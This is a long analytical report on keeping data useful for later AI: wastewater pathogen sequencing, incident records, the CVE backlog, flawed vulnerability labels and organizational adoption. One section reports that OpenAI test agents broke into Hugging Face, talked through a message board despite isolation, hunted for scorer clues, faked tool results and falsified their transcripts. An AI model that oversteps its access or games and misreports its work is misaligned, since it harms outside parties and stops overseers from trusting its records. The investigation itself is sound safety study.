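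reads a week. In the most favorable data for the COVID-19 virus, *R* was 2.4 × 10^−7, or about one read in 4 million. If analysts need 100 reads and want to notice the virus before 1% of people have caught it, the formula gives about 420 million reads a week. Grimm and colleagues' fuller model gives 430 million.

The results depend heavily on whose data they use. The table shows their estimates for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, using data from studies led by Crits-Christoph and Rothman in California and by Spurbeck in Ohio. Costs are for one site, with detection at 100 reads.

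| Source of data | Virus's share of reads at 1% weekly infection | Weekly reads to detect it at 1% infected | Yearly cost, detection at 1% infected | Yearly cost, detection at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph | 1 in 4 million | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman | 1 in 16 million | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Spurbeck | 1 in 2.6 billion | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

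Between the first row and the last, the virus's share of reads differs about 600-fold, even after the model adjusts for local infection rates. Grimm and colleagues attribute such differences to the sewers and to laboratory methods. For example, stormwater dilutes the virus, and warmth or a long trip through the pipes can destroy it. Detection also depends heavily on the virus. Norovirus, which causes vomiting and diarrhea and spreads through feces, is much easier to find in sewage, and detecting it at 1% would cost between $52,200 and $141,000 a year.

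A laboratory can improve its chances of detection with hybrid capture, which uses molecular probes to pull out genetic material from a chosen list of viruses. With a panel for about 40 respiratory viruses, the yearly cost of detection at 0.01% fell from $1.98 million to $69,100 with the Crits-Christoph data, and from $7.87 million to $287,000 with the Rothman data. But the probes may miss a virus unlike any on the list.

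Swabs can also raise *R*. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* estimates that the share in pooled swabs at the same infection rate has a median of 1.9 × 10^−6. That is about eight times the best wastewater figure. The mean is about 150 times the median, so a few pools contain far more virus than the rest. A swab program's success therefore depends partly on whether it happens to sample people carrying a lot of virus.

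The formula also shows how much earlier a virus could be detected if AI needed fewer reads to recognize it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week would collect 100 reads of the virus after about 0.4% of people had caught it in the Crits-Christoph conditions, and after 1.6% in the Rothman conditions. In the Spurbeck conditions, it would have only 38 reads after everyone had been infected. If AI could recognize the threat from 10 reads, the first two percentages would fall to 0.04% and 0.16%, and detection would be possible in the Spurbeck conditions after 26% of people had been infected. However, AI that relied on fewer reads would probably raise more false alarms unless it had detailed data on ordinary sewage for comparison.

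A laboratory can sometimes detect a known virus in sewage when very few people are known to be infected. A network that SecureBio belongs to detected measles in a sewer system serving more than a million people, only one of whom was a known case. SecureBio notes that this does not establish the method's sensitivity, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed.

### Programs running in 2025 and 2026

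That network is CASPER, the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs, which runs the largest public effort of this kind. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes its data from December 2023 to December 2025. The network sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people, at about a billion read pairs per sample. The total was 1.2 trillion read pairs, or 358 trillion bases, more than 200 times as much as METAGENE-1 was trained on.

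The data rise and fall with PCR and clinical measurements of COVID-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus. This improves on *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, a 2023 study in which untargeted sequencing was not sensitive enough to track human viruses.

At $3 per billion bases, a typical CASPER sample costs about $900 to sequence, before labor and preparation. Grimm and colleagues used published price lists, so their dollar figures may now be somewhat high.

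Results have usually taken about two weeks. In March 2026, SecureBio reported a record of seven days from taking a sample to notifying a local health partner of measles. Later that year, the OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million to cut the usual delay to three days within a year, raise its weekly volume to 80 billion read pairs, and extend its Boston nasal swab program to three more cities. The program had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March. SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risk. It says that a separate team does this work and that the grant places no limits on what it can publish.

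If infections double every week, they grow threefold in eleven days, so a laboratory that takes eleven days longer to produce results would need about three times as much sequencing to raise the alarm at the same stage of the outbreak. If infections double every three days, they grow almost 13-fold. SecureBio expects most of the gain in speed to come from faster transport, automated preparation and better use of computers, none of which requires an advance in AI.

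The planned volume is large because detecting a virus this way takes many reads. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that a laboratory would need three of Illumina's largest runs a week, or about 75 billion reads, to flag a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. Detection at 2% would be far too late to stop an outbreak with obvious symptoms, which doctors would notice first. The project mainly targets stealth pathogens, such as a faster-spreading version of HIV, that could infect a large part of the population before many people fell ill.

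Government programs cover many more people but mostly use PCR. Adalja and colleagues report that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, which supported 1,500 sites and covered 45% of the population. Funding fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. They cite a Houston program that does metagenomic testing for as little as $500 a sample. Testing 1,000 sewer systems twice a week at that price would cost $52 million a year. But they don't give the $500 test's sequencing depth, and a shallow test would detect a new virus much later than CASPER would.

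IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal metagenomic system. Of this, $44 million would pay for swabbing travelers at 20 airports. In IFP's simulations, this would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travelers had caught it. Testing airplane wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a virus before 0.04% had caught it. IFP says nobody can predict which use of AI will work best, and it wants the government to publish the data so that many groups can experiment.

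The UK Health Security Agency is developing wastewater monitoring for pathogens with money from a national security budget. Denmark's Statens Serum Institut coordinates a project in which 26 European countries are trying to make their wastewater methods more alike.

### Baselines and stored samples

Recognizing an unusual sequence requires knowing which sequences are usual. *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance* measured the background levels of three harmful microbes. The bacterium *E. coli* made up about 1% of reads and appeared in every sample, while *Candida auris*, a dangerous fungus, appeared in only 2% of one group of samples. A few reads of *Candida auris* may therefore justify calling the nearest hospital, even though the same number of *E. coli* reads would be unremarkable.

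When nobody can identify a sequence, its past counts may be the only evidence of whether it is spreading. Suppose an unknown sequence turns up in 40 reads this week. It could come from a bacterium that has lived in the pipes for decades, but if the counts for the previous five weeks were 0, 0, 5, 11 and 19, something is spreading. A laboratory that started sampling this week would need several more weeks to find out, while infections continued to double.

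Each sewer system needs its own baseline. Mukhedkar, Stosic and colleagues (2026), in *Strong catchment-specific structuring of Swedish wastewater microbiomes*, found that the microbes in sewage differ markedly from one system to another. The microbes also change with the seasons, so a useful baseline needs at least a full year of data, and preferably several. Collection therefore has to start well before the baseline is needed.

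A change of method can also ruin a baseline. If a laboratory adopts a better way of concentrating viruses, every virus may seem to surge in the same week. To prevent this, laboratories can run the old and new methods on the same samples for a while, so that a later AI can learn to convert between their results.

Programs should keep the raw reads too. A summary that lists 300 known species leaves out the unidentified reads that better software might identify. Freezing leftover samples also helps, because a laboratory can sequence them again more deeply, or with a method that does not exist yet. Once scientists had identified mpox clade Ib, for example, they could have tested old samples to find out where it had been. Freezers cost money and RNA decays if samples thaw, so a program might keep a small portion of every sample for a year and a selection for longer.

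The baseline also includes explanations of past alarms. The mumps vaccine strain and the engineered cytomegalovirus looked suspicious until someone traced them. If analysts record each explanation next to the original reads, a later AI can learn what harmless oddities look like. It might then need fewer reads to detect a threat, without raising more false alarms.

### Formats, metadata and access

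AI should make some of today's data cleaning unnecessary. It can already convert file formats, and a later system could probably reconcile most differences in how laboratories name their columns. But it cannot recover a measurement nobody recorded. For example, if nobody noted that a storm doubled the flow through a wastewater plant on the day of a sample, the amount of virus will seem to have halved.

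The most valuable metadata (information about a sample and how it was handled) are facts that disappear quickly. They include the time and place of collection, the flow through the wastewater plant, the number of people it serves, the storage temperature, and the exact version of each laboratory method. Adalja and colleagues note that a signal from a sewer system serving 10,000 people means something very different from the same signal in one serving a million, yet current standards provide no way to account for this. They want the CDC to set minimum standards for any program that receives federal money or contributes to national data.

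Access is harder to fix, because it depends on agreements between institutions. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programs do not routinely send their results even to the nearest city, and that civilian and military systems run largely in parallel. They call this a problem of governance rather than technology. Lungfish, a research project with more than 20 wastewater sites, shares data publicly from only eight of them. Sharing requires permission from each city and utility, and a city may worry about being blamed for an outbreak or about what its sewage reveals. Untargeted sequencing can pick up human DNA, signs of how common HIV is in a neighborhood, or one of the dangerous organisms that American laboratories must report by law. Institutions can decide before an emergency, rather than hurriedly during one, who may see such findings, how long to keep the data and which human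 reads to remove.

The tracking of foodborne disease shows that wide data sharing is possible. The National Academies' *Accelerating the Use of Pathogen Genomics and Metagenomics in Public Health* (2025) describes how the US National Institutes of Health combines data on foodborne illness from several federal programs in one public system. IFP wants a similar system for metagenomic data, with publication within 24 hours. In mid-2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory was still uploading its data by hand in large batches, which was enough to train a model but too slow to be useful for an alert.

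### Is detection worth much without a response?

Public health agencies have bought detection systems before without planning how to respond to a detection. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites BioWatch, an American program that tests city air for biological weapons. Local officials lost trust in it because of its false positives, and they also lacked agreed procedures for responding. During the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in dairy cows, several cities found H5 virus in their sewage and began expensive investigations. The virus had come from milk-processing plants and from water used to wash farm vehicles.

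Better AI could turn a technical report into plain language and point out that anthrax bacteria are normal in the soil around Uvalde, Texas, whereas a report of Nipah virus in Nashville is probably a laboratory error. But it cannot give a health official the authority to close an airport or make a mayor trust a warning. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security therefore wants agencies to agree on levels of concern, decide who acts at each level, and practice together while engineers are still building the detection systems. Its model is PulseNet, the American network for tracing foodborne outbreaks, which introduced common methods and trained local staff along with genome sequencing. The network prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saves $500 million a year.

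During the COVID-19 pandemic, wastewater results helped officials send antibody treatments to places where the dominant variant was susceptible to them. Doctors might also have no reason to respond to a stealth pathogen until someone detected it. These are good reasons to build detection, but the complaint about BioWatch still applies, because that program also had a serious threat to look for. An alert is much more useful where officials have rehearsed their response and have stockpiles of protective equipment to hand out. A program with $10 million for new sites would probably benefit from spending some of it on rehearsals.

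The objection applies less to the archive, because scientists can use old reads and frozen samples years later, even if nobody acted on them at the time. Routine uses, such as tracking measles and influenza, also give cities a reason to keep paying for collection, much as crystallographers kept the Protein Data Bank going long before AlphaFold.

### Could the data help someone design a pathogen?

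Biological data can be dual use, meaning it can help attackers as well as defenders, but the danger varies greatly with the kind of data. A fragment of a common cold virus from a sewer is of little use to an attacker, because public databases already contain the whole genome. Laboratory measurements of which mutations help a virus spread or escape immunity are much more worrying, particularly if someone could train an AI system on them to propose new mutations.

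Some biosecurity researchers have proposed tiered access, which would keep most biological data open to everyone. Scientists who wanted more sensitive data would have to identify themselves and explain their purpose, and they might be able to analyze the most dangerous data only on secure computers that prevent copying. Supporters argue for controlling new experimental results because an attacker would find them hard to produce and nobody can recall them after publication. Critics reply that such rules would slow vaccine and test developers, favor wealthy institutions, and achieve little where similar data is already public. They also doubt that anyone can reliably judge in advance which data is dangerous.

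Routine wastewater reads would mostly belong in the open tier, after software has removed the human sequences. That fits IFP's proposal, which compares metagenomic data to the weather radar data that the US government gives away. Unlike a storm, however, an attacker could use published information to avoid detection, by looking up which cities a program samples and testing a design against its software. SecureBio publishes many of its methods and site locations, and it plans to hire outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. It could share the raw data freely while keeping any unfixed gaps private.

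The hardest case is a sample that seems to contain an engineered pathogen. If a program publishes the genome within 24 hours, laboratories can start work on tests and vaccines, but other people may also be able to copy the pathogen. Automatic publication would leave no time to weigh that benefit against the risk, so a program that promises it needs a written exception and a named person who can use it at any time, including weekends and holidays.

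## What makes incident records useful to a later AI?

An incident record is a structured account of a failure, attack or near miss, with labels for its cause, course and outcome. A later AI can learn from such records to recognize similar incidents, and its developers can use other records to test whether it does. Researchers can also study the records to find out why incidents happen. Most public collections hold short, labeled summaries. An AI could learn much more from the raw logs, but these usually stay with the victim and are eventually deleted.

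### What to keep

Suppose criminals use a stolen password to enter a hospital's network, then lock its files ten days later. A full record of the attack would have six parts.

| Part of the record | In the hospital's case | What a later AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Every login and file access for several weeks | Find warning signs that nobody noticed |
| Timeline | Password used on day 1, backups deleted on day 9, files locked on day 11 | Work out how early an alarm could have come |
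| Cause | Stolen password, no second login step | Compare ways to prevent the attack |
| Outcome | Four days of canceled operations | Separate serious incidents from minor ones |
| Near misses | A clinic where a second login step stopped the same criminals | See which protections work |
| Uneventful cases | An ordinary month at the same hospital | Learn what normal activity looks like |

People tend to leave out the last two, because nobody investigates an ordinary month. But without them, an AI can easily misjudge causes. If 70% of attacked hospitals used a certain remote-access program, the program looks dangerous until someone finds that 70% of the other hospitals used it too.

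Logs are the most urgent part of an incident record to preserve. Many organizations delete them after a few months to save storage, and no later AI can recover them.

### How many records does a detector need?

Suppose 1 in 10,000 events on a network belongs to an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attack events but wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In a million events, it catches 99 of the 100 attack events and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are correct.

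In general, if *p* is the share of events that are incidents, *s* the share of incidents the detector catches, and *f* the share of normal events it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change this result. For half of the alarms to be correct, developers would have to reduce *f* from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. That would require a great many records of normal activity, including the odd but harmless events that most resemble attacks.

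Developers also need records to measure how good a detector is. Suppose they want to show that it misses fewer than 1% of incidents. A detector that missed exactly 1% would have a 0.99^*n* chance of catching all of *n* test incidents, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So if a detector catches about 300 incidents without a miss, its developers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. If it misses one, they need 473 incidents to support the same claim. Similarly, to show a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 normal events with no false alarm.

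The test incidents must be independent of each other, and the AI must not have trained on them. If one criminal group attacks 300 computers in one weekend, that is closer to a single incident than to 300. If a certain kind of attack happens 20 times a year, even a perfect reporting system needs 15 years to collect 300 incidents. Staged attacks can supply some of the missing cases, but they show only how the detector handles attacks that testers thought of.

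### The CVE list and its backlog

The largest labeled collection in computer security lists flaws rather than attacks. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly reported software flaw a number and a short record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies these records into its National Vulnerability Database. Analysts there add a severity score and a list of affected products, a process NIST calls enrichment.

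Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, and that another count stood at 97,664 the next morning. There were about 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

NIST's analysts had fallen behind long before that. A support contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. It also found that NIST had never processed more than 5,000 flaws in a month. Nearly 17,500 new flaws entered the database in October 2026, according to a Yahoo Finance calculation in IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'*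 (2026).

In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to use, along with those in software that the federal government uses and in critical software such as operating systems and browsers. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports.

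Labeling only the highest-risk flaws is a sensible way to use scarce analysts, but it makes the labels harder to learn from. From 2026 on, flaws in less important software will often lack NIST's labels, so an AI that compares years could mistake a change of policy for a change in the flaws. Funding for the CVE list is also uncertain. The program nearly collapsed in 2025 when its federal contract was about to expire, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

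Even the finished labels are less reliable than they look. When the inspector general's evaluators independently scored the severity of flaws, their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and double-check each score, so they probably agree more often. But they work only from public information, and the software's maker may know much more.

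For a while, NIST also had no way to record where a label came from. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing its own enrichment data in May 2024, but NIST would not use it until March 2025 because its system would have presented CISA's work as NIST's. Storing each label with its source avoids this problem and lets a later AI learn which sources to trust. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CISA published a framework for improving the quality of the CVE records themselves.

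The most useful label for a defender is whether attackers have used a flaw, but estimates of the share of flaws used differ about sixfold. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attacks on about 1 in 431 (0.23%) of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) puts VulnCheck's figure at about 1.4%. The two companies observe different attacks, and VulnCheck's count may include older flaws that attackers first used in 2026.

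That difference matters a lot to anyone who trains an AI to predict which flaws attackers will use. If the AI catches 99% of those flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 58% of its warnings are right at VulnCheck's rate but only 19% at Google's. Developers could triple the share of correct warnings they report just by switching from Google's definition to VulnCheck's.

Google notes that cloud companies often repair flaws that AI has found in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws never reach the list. The records also have no standard field for AI's role in a discovery, so nobody can use them to measure precisely how much AI has contributed.

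### Collections of attacks and AI failures

The VERIS Community Database, which Verizon's security researchers started in 2013, describes roughly 10,000 actual attacks and data breaches. For each, contributors record who acted, what they did, which equipment or data they affected, and what harm followed, and they can mark any of these as unknown. They work mainly from news stories and official breach notices. US healthcare incidents make up a large share of the database because American law requires hospitals to disclose breaches, so an AI trained on it could wrongly conclude that criminals prefer hospitals to factories.

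The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, does the same for harm from AI systems. Editors group news reports about the same event under one number, and the collection passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Researchers have added more detailed labels for causes and types of harm, but only to some incidents.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of editors to scan news from around the world, pick out events that seem to involve harm or danger from AI, and group the articles. This lets it cover thousands of events, but the software can misread a story or count one event twice. In 2025 the OECD also proposed a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, so that countries could combine their records.

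All three collections depend heavily on what becomes public. Newspapers seldom report a failure that a company notices and fixes quickly, so the collections include few near misses. A rise in recorded AI incidents may also partly reflect growing interest from reporters. The collections can still show which kinds of harm occur and help researchers find cases to study, but they contain almost none of the logs an AI would need to recognize a new incident while it is happening.

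### How bad labels flattered vulnerability detectors

Research on finding flaws in code shows how much harm poor labels can do. Around 2020, researchers built large training sets by collecting repairs from open-source projects and labeling as vulnerable every function that a repair had changed. But programmers often tidy other code while fixing a flaw, so many of those functions had never been vulnerable. When researchers checked a sample from BigVul, a popular set of this kind, only about 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable really were.

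Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built a more carefully constructed dataset called PrimeVul. They labeled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function the fix changed, or if the National Vulnerability Database named it in its description of the flaw. They also removed duplicates, which had put the same code in both the training and test sets, and tested models on code newer than the training code.

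One model with 7 billion parameters scored 68 on BigVul but 3 on PrimeVul. A score of 100 would mean that it found every flaw and raised no false alarms. GPT-4 did little better than guessing at telling a flawed function from its repaired version. Bad labels don't explain the whole drop, because PrimeVul also removed duplicates and changed the mix of code. But researchers had spent years comparing models on scores that were a poor measure of whether they could find flaws.

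Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) argue in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that people usually can't tell from a single function whether it is vulnerable. For example, a function that copies text without checking its length is dangerous if strangers can choose the text, but harmless if the program has already checked the length. They also showed that, just by counting words, a model could score well on datasets that label single functions as vulnerable or safe.

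AI can find flaws despite the low scores on PrimeVul, as the surge of CVE records in 2026 shows. The systems in DARPA's 2025 contest could read the whole program and prove many of the flaws they found with an input that made it crash. A record that contains the full program, the repair and the triggering input will be useful for much longer than a single function marked "vulnerable", because a later AI can run the input to check the label.

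PrimeVul also shows that a dataset can be good enough for training but too noisy for a strict test. Its creators found that roughly 90% of its "vulnerable" labels are correct. A perfect detector would not flag the mislabeled 10%, so it would be scored as missing 10% of the flaws. Researchers therefore can't use PrimeVul to show that a detector misses fewer than 1%.

### What OpenAI's records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

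In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, to spend six days at its offices with the surviving records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the researchers worked and how far they trust their results.

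The researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of an improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The researchers reassembled about 1.2 million fragments into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

METR used these to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Judging from the transcripts, the agents seem mainly to have wanted clues about how their tasks were automatically scored. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. They also put a lot of effort into falsifying their own transcripts. With only a record of their actions, this would look like an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff, but in the cases METR saw, their reasoning was about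 fooling the automatic scorer.

The first transcripts were very incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. To check them, METR took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the transcript where each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then used a simpler search to collect every transcript in which an agent had accessed the board. In a new sample of the board's messages, well over 95% came from agents in the enlarged set. Anyone who receives records from a company can use this check if they have a second source to compare them with.

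Other gaps in the records took more work to fill or could not be filled. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between, so METR had to reconstruct those times. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. At least 96 contained tool results that the agents had faked, though METR noticed only small and obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages but cannot rule it out.

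An organization could avoid most of these problems cheaply by timestamping each action and continuously copying the logs to a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

The records also lacked a comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, but METR's analysis covers only those that took part in the message board. METR found that many of them had received impossible tasks, and it suspects that this drove them to look for ways to cheat. A random sample of agents that never found the board would have helped show how much difference an impossible task made.

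METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and described one plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

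GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### Keeping training records for a later audit

If OpenAI keeps the transcripts, a more reliable AI can reread them in 2028 and correct the first analysis. But the July transcripts are not enough to fully explain why the agents were willing to behave as they did, because that depends on their training. METR's investigation did not cover this question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behavior and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

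To find out when a behavior began and what the model was practicing at the time, investigators need snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and records of the tasks and rewards between them. Suppose a company has 64 snapshots and the last one cheats on impossible tasks. An auditor can test the middle one first. If it cheats too, the behavior began in the first half of training, and if not, in the second half. By continuing to halve the range, the auditor needs only six tests to find the first snapshot that cheats, provided the behavior persisted once it appeared. The auditor can then check the records to see what the model practiced just before that snapshot.

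Storing model snapshots would not cost much. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 snapshots need about 200 terabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of about $20 per terabyte per month, that costs about $4,000 a month. The records of what the model did during training could take much more space, so a company might keep all of them for a year and a random sample for longer.

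Security is a stronger reason for companies to hesitate. Anyone who steals a snapshot has the model, possibly from before the company trained it to refuse dangerous requests. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and METR could not ask it anything. That was a reasonable precaution, and auditors can still test the model later, but only if OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, the key, and the software needed to run it.

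Auditors also need to trust that nobody has changed the records since they were made. METR had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed nothing to contradict this. A company could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's records and immediately give it to an outside body. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but if anyone later edited a transcript, the records would no longer match it.

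So far, access depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates METR's investigation covered, agreed with METR on its seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. In an online comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress legislate on incident reporting by AI companies. Such a law would be of limited use for finding causes unless it also required companies to keep the underlying records.

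### Will old incidents resemble new ones?

Attackers change their methods, so a detector trained on last year's attacks may miss new ones. Statistics about attacks also go out of date. According to VulnCheck, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An AI that learned from the 2025 figures would overestimate how long defenders have to respond.

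Developers can measure how quickly their records lose value by training on incidents up to a given date and testing on later ones, as PrimeVul does with code. Some parts of a record stay useful longer than others. A criminal group may abandon a particular program within weeks, but people have been stealing passwords for decades. Records of ordinary activity help detect unfamiliar attacks, just as a sewage baseline helps detect unknown viruses. These records also go out of date when an organization changes its software, so somebody has to keep collecting them.

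### Will victims share their records?

A company that has lost customers' data may fear lawsuits, embarrassment or a second attack if it publishes the details. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before releasing anything. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The program has received about two million reports, many of them about events that no investigator would otherwise have heard of. But these are mostly short accounts from memory, and removing a name from a paragraph is easier than removing every trace of a company from its network logs.

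Incident records can be kept private now and still be useful later. A hospital can keep its logs on its own computers and agree now to let an approved AI analyze them there later and send out only its conclusions. It could also agree to release them after ten years, when most of the passwords and flaws they reveal will be harmless. Without such an agreement, the hospital will probably delete them.

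### Raw data or better labels?

A later AI could probably relabel most incidents itself, as long as the raw data survives. If the severity scale changes, the AI can rescore every incident from the original reports, but it cannot reconstruct the evidence from a score of 7.5. An organization with a limited budget should therefore save complete logs before it pays anyone to improve the labels.

Some labels record facts that never appear in the logs. The logs may show that an engineer dismissed a warning at 2 a.m., but only the engineer can explain that the same warning had been false on each of the previous thirty nights. Somebody has to ask within days, while people still remember. Such labels also record whether the victim paid a ransom and how many patients had to go elsewhere.

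Test sets also need careful labels, because developers cannot use an AI's own labels to show that the AI is right. Labeling a test set is a much smaller job than labeling everything. If a thorough investigation takes one person two days, 300 incidents would take 600 working days, or a little under three years. At the same rate, the 100,000 flaws on the 2026 CVE list would take about 900 years.

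## What must an organization change before it can use AI labor at scale?

An organization can use AI labor only as fast as it can check, approve and put into effect what the AI produces. In 2026, AI found flaws and wrote code faster than many organizations could complete these steps. To get more protection from stronger AI, they will have to speed these steps up, mostly by deciding in advance what AI may do alone, who approves the rest and how to undo a mistake.

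### Absorptive capacity and electric motors

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. For example, a company that has never employed a chemist may not notice useful chemistry published by a rival. They also thought the ability builds on itself, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up.

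AI weakens part of Cohen and Levinthal's argument because it can supply much of the missing knowledge. A hospital without security experts can ask an AI system to explain a flaw in plain language. But someone at the hospital still has to judge whether the explanation is right and whether the repair will interrupt patient care. Catching up may also be easier than the argument implies, since a later model may need less skill to use than the one a firm skipped.

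In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because builders could then put up single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half around 1920.

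An organization that adds AI to one step of an old procedure is like a factory that attached a new motor to its old shafts. The delay could be much shorter this time. Factory owners did not want to scrap sound buildings, but a software company can change its review rules in an afternoon and use AI to help write the new ones. Hospitals and water companies are more like the factories David described because they depend on old equipment, long contracts and safety regulations.

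### A queue of 500 flaws a week

Suppose AI finds 500 real flaws a week in an organization's software. The staff have 240 hours a week for repairs, and each repair takes six hours to review, test and deploy, so they finish 40. If *F* is the number of flaws found each week, *H* the staff hours available and *h* the hours each repair takes, the number of fixes per week is

min(*F*, *H*/*h*).

| What changes | Flaws found a week | Fixes deployed a week | Flaws waiting after a year |
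|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 40 | 23,920 |
| Ten times more AI searches for flaws | 5,000 | 40 | 257,920 |
| Review capacity doubles | 500 | 80 | 21,840 |
| AI cuts staff time per fix to two hours | 500 | 120 | 19,760 |

Searching ten times as much adds no fixes. Doubling review capacity doubles the number of fixes, but the organization still falls further behind every week. Without either change, a flaw that joins the queue after a year will wait 598 weeks, or more than eleven years.

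More AI labor helps if it goes to the slowest step. In the last row, AI might run the tests and prepare the evidence so that a reviewer needs only two hours to reach a decision. The gain lasts until another step becomes the slowest. If staff approve 120 fixes a week but the organization can interrupt its systems only on Sunday nights, with time to install 60, the other 60 will have to wait.

The organization also gets more protection from the same 40 fixes if it chooses them well. Suppose attackers would use one flaw in 100, or five of each week's 500. If staff pick 40 at random, they will fix 0.4 of those five on average. If AI ranks all five among the first 40, staff will fix every one. That would be a 12.5-fold improvement without extra reviewers, although nobody yet has a ranking that good.

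### Project Glasswing's record

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give organizations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. It doesn't give the total number fixed, but some partners kept up with fixing the flaws they found. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150.

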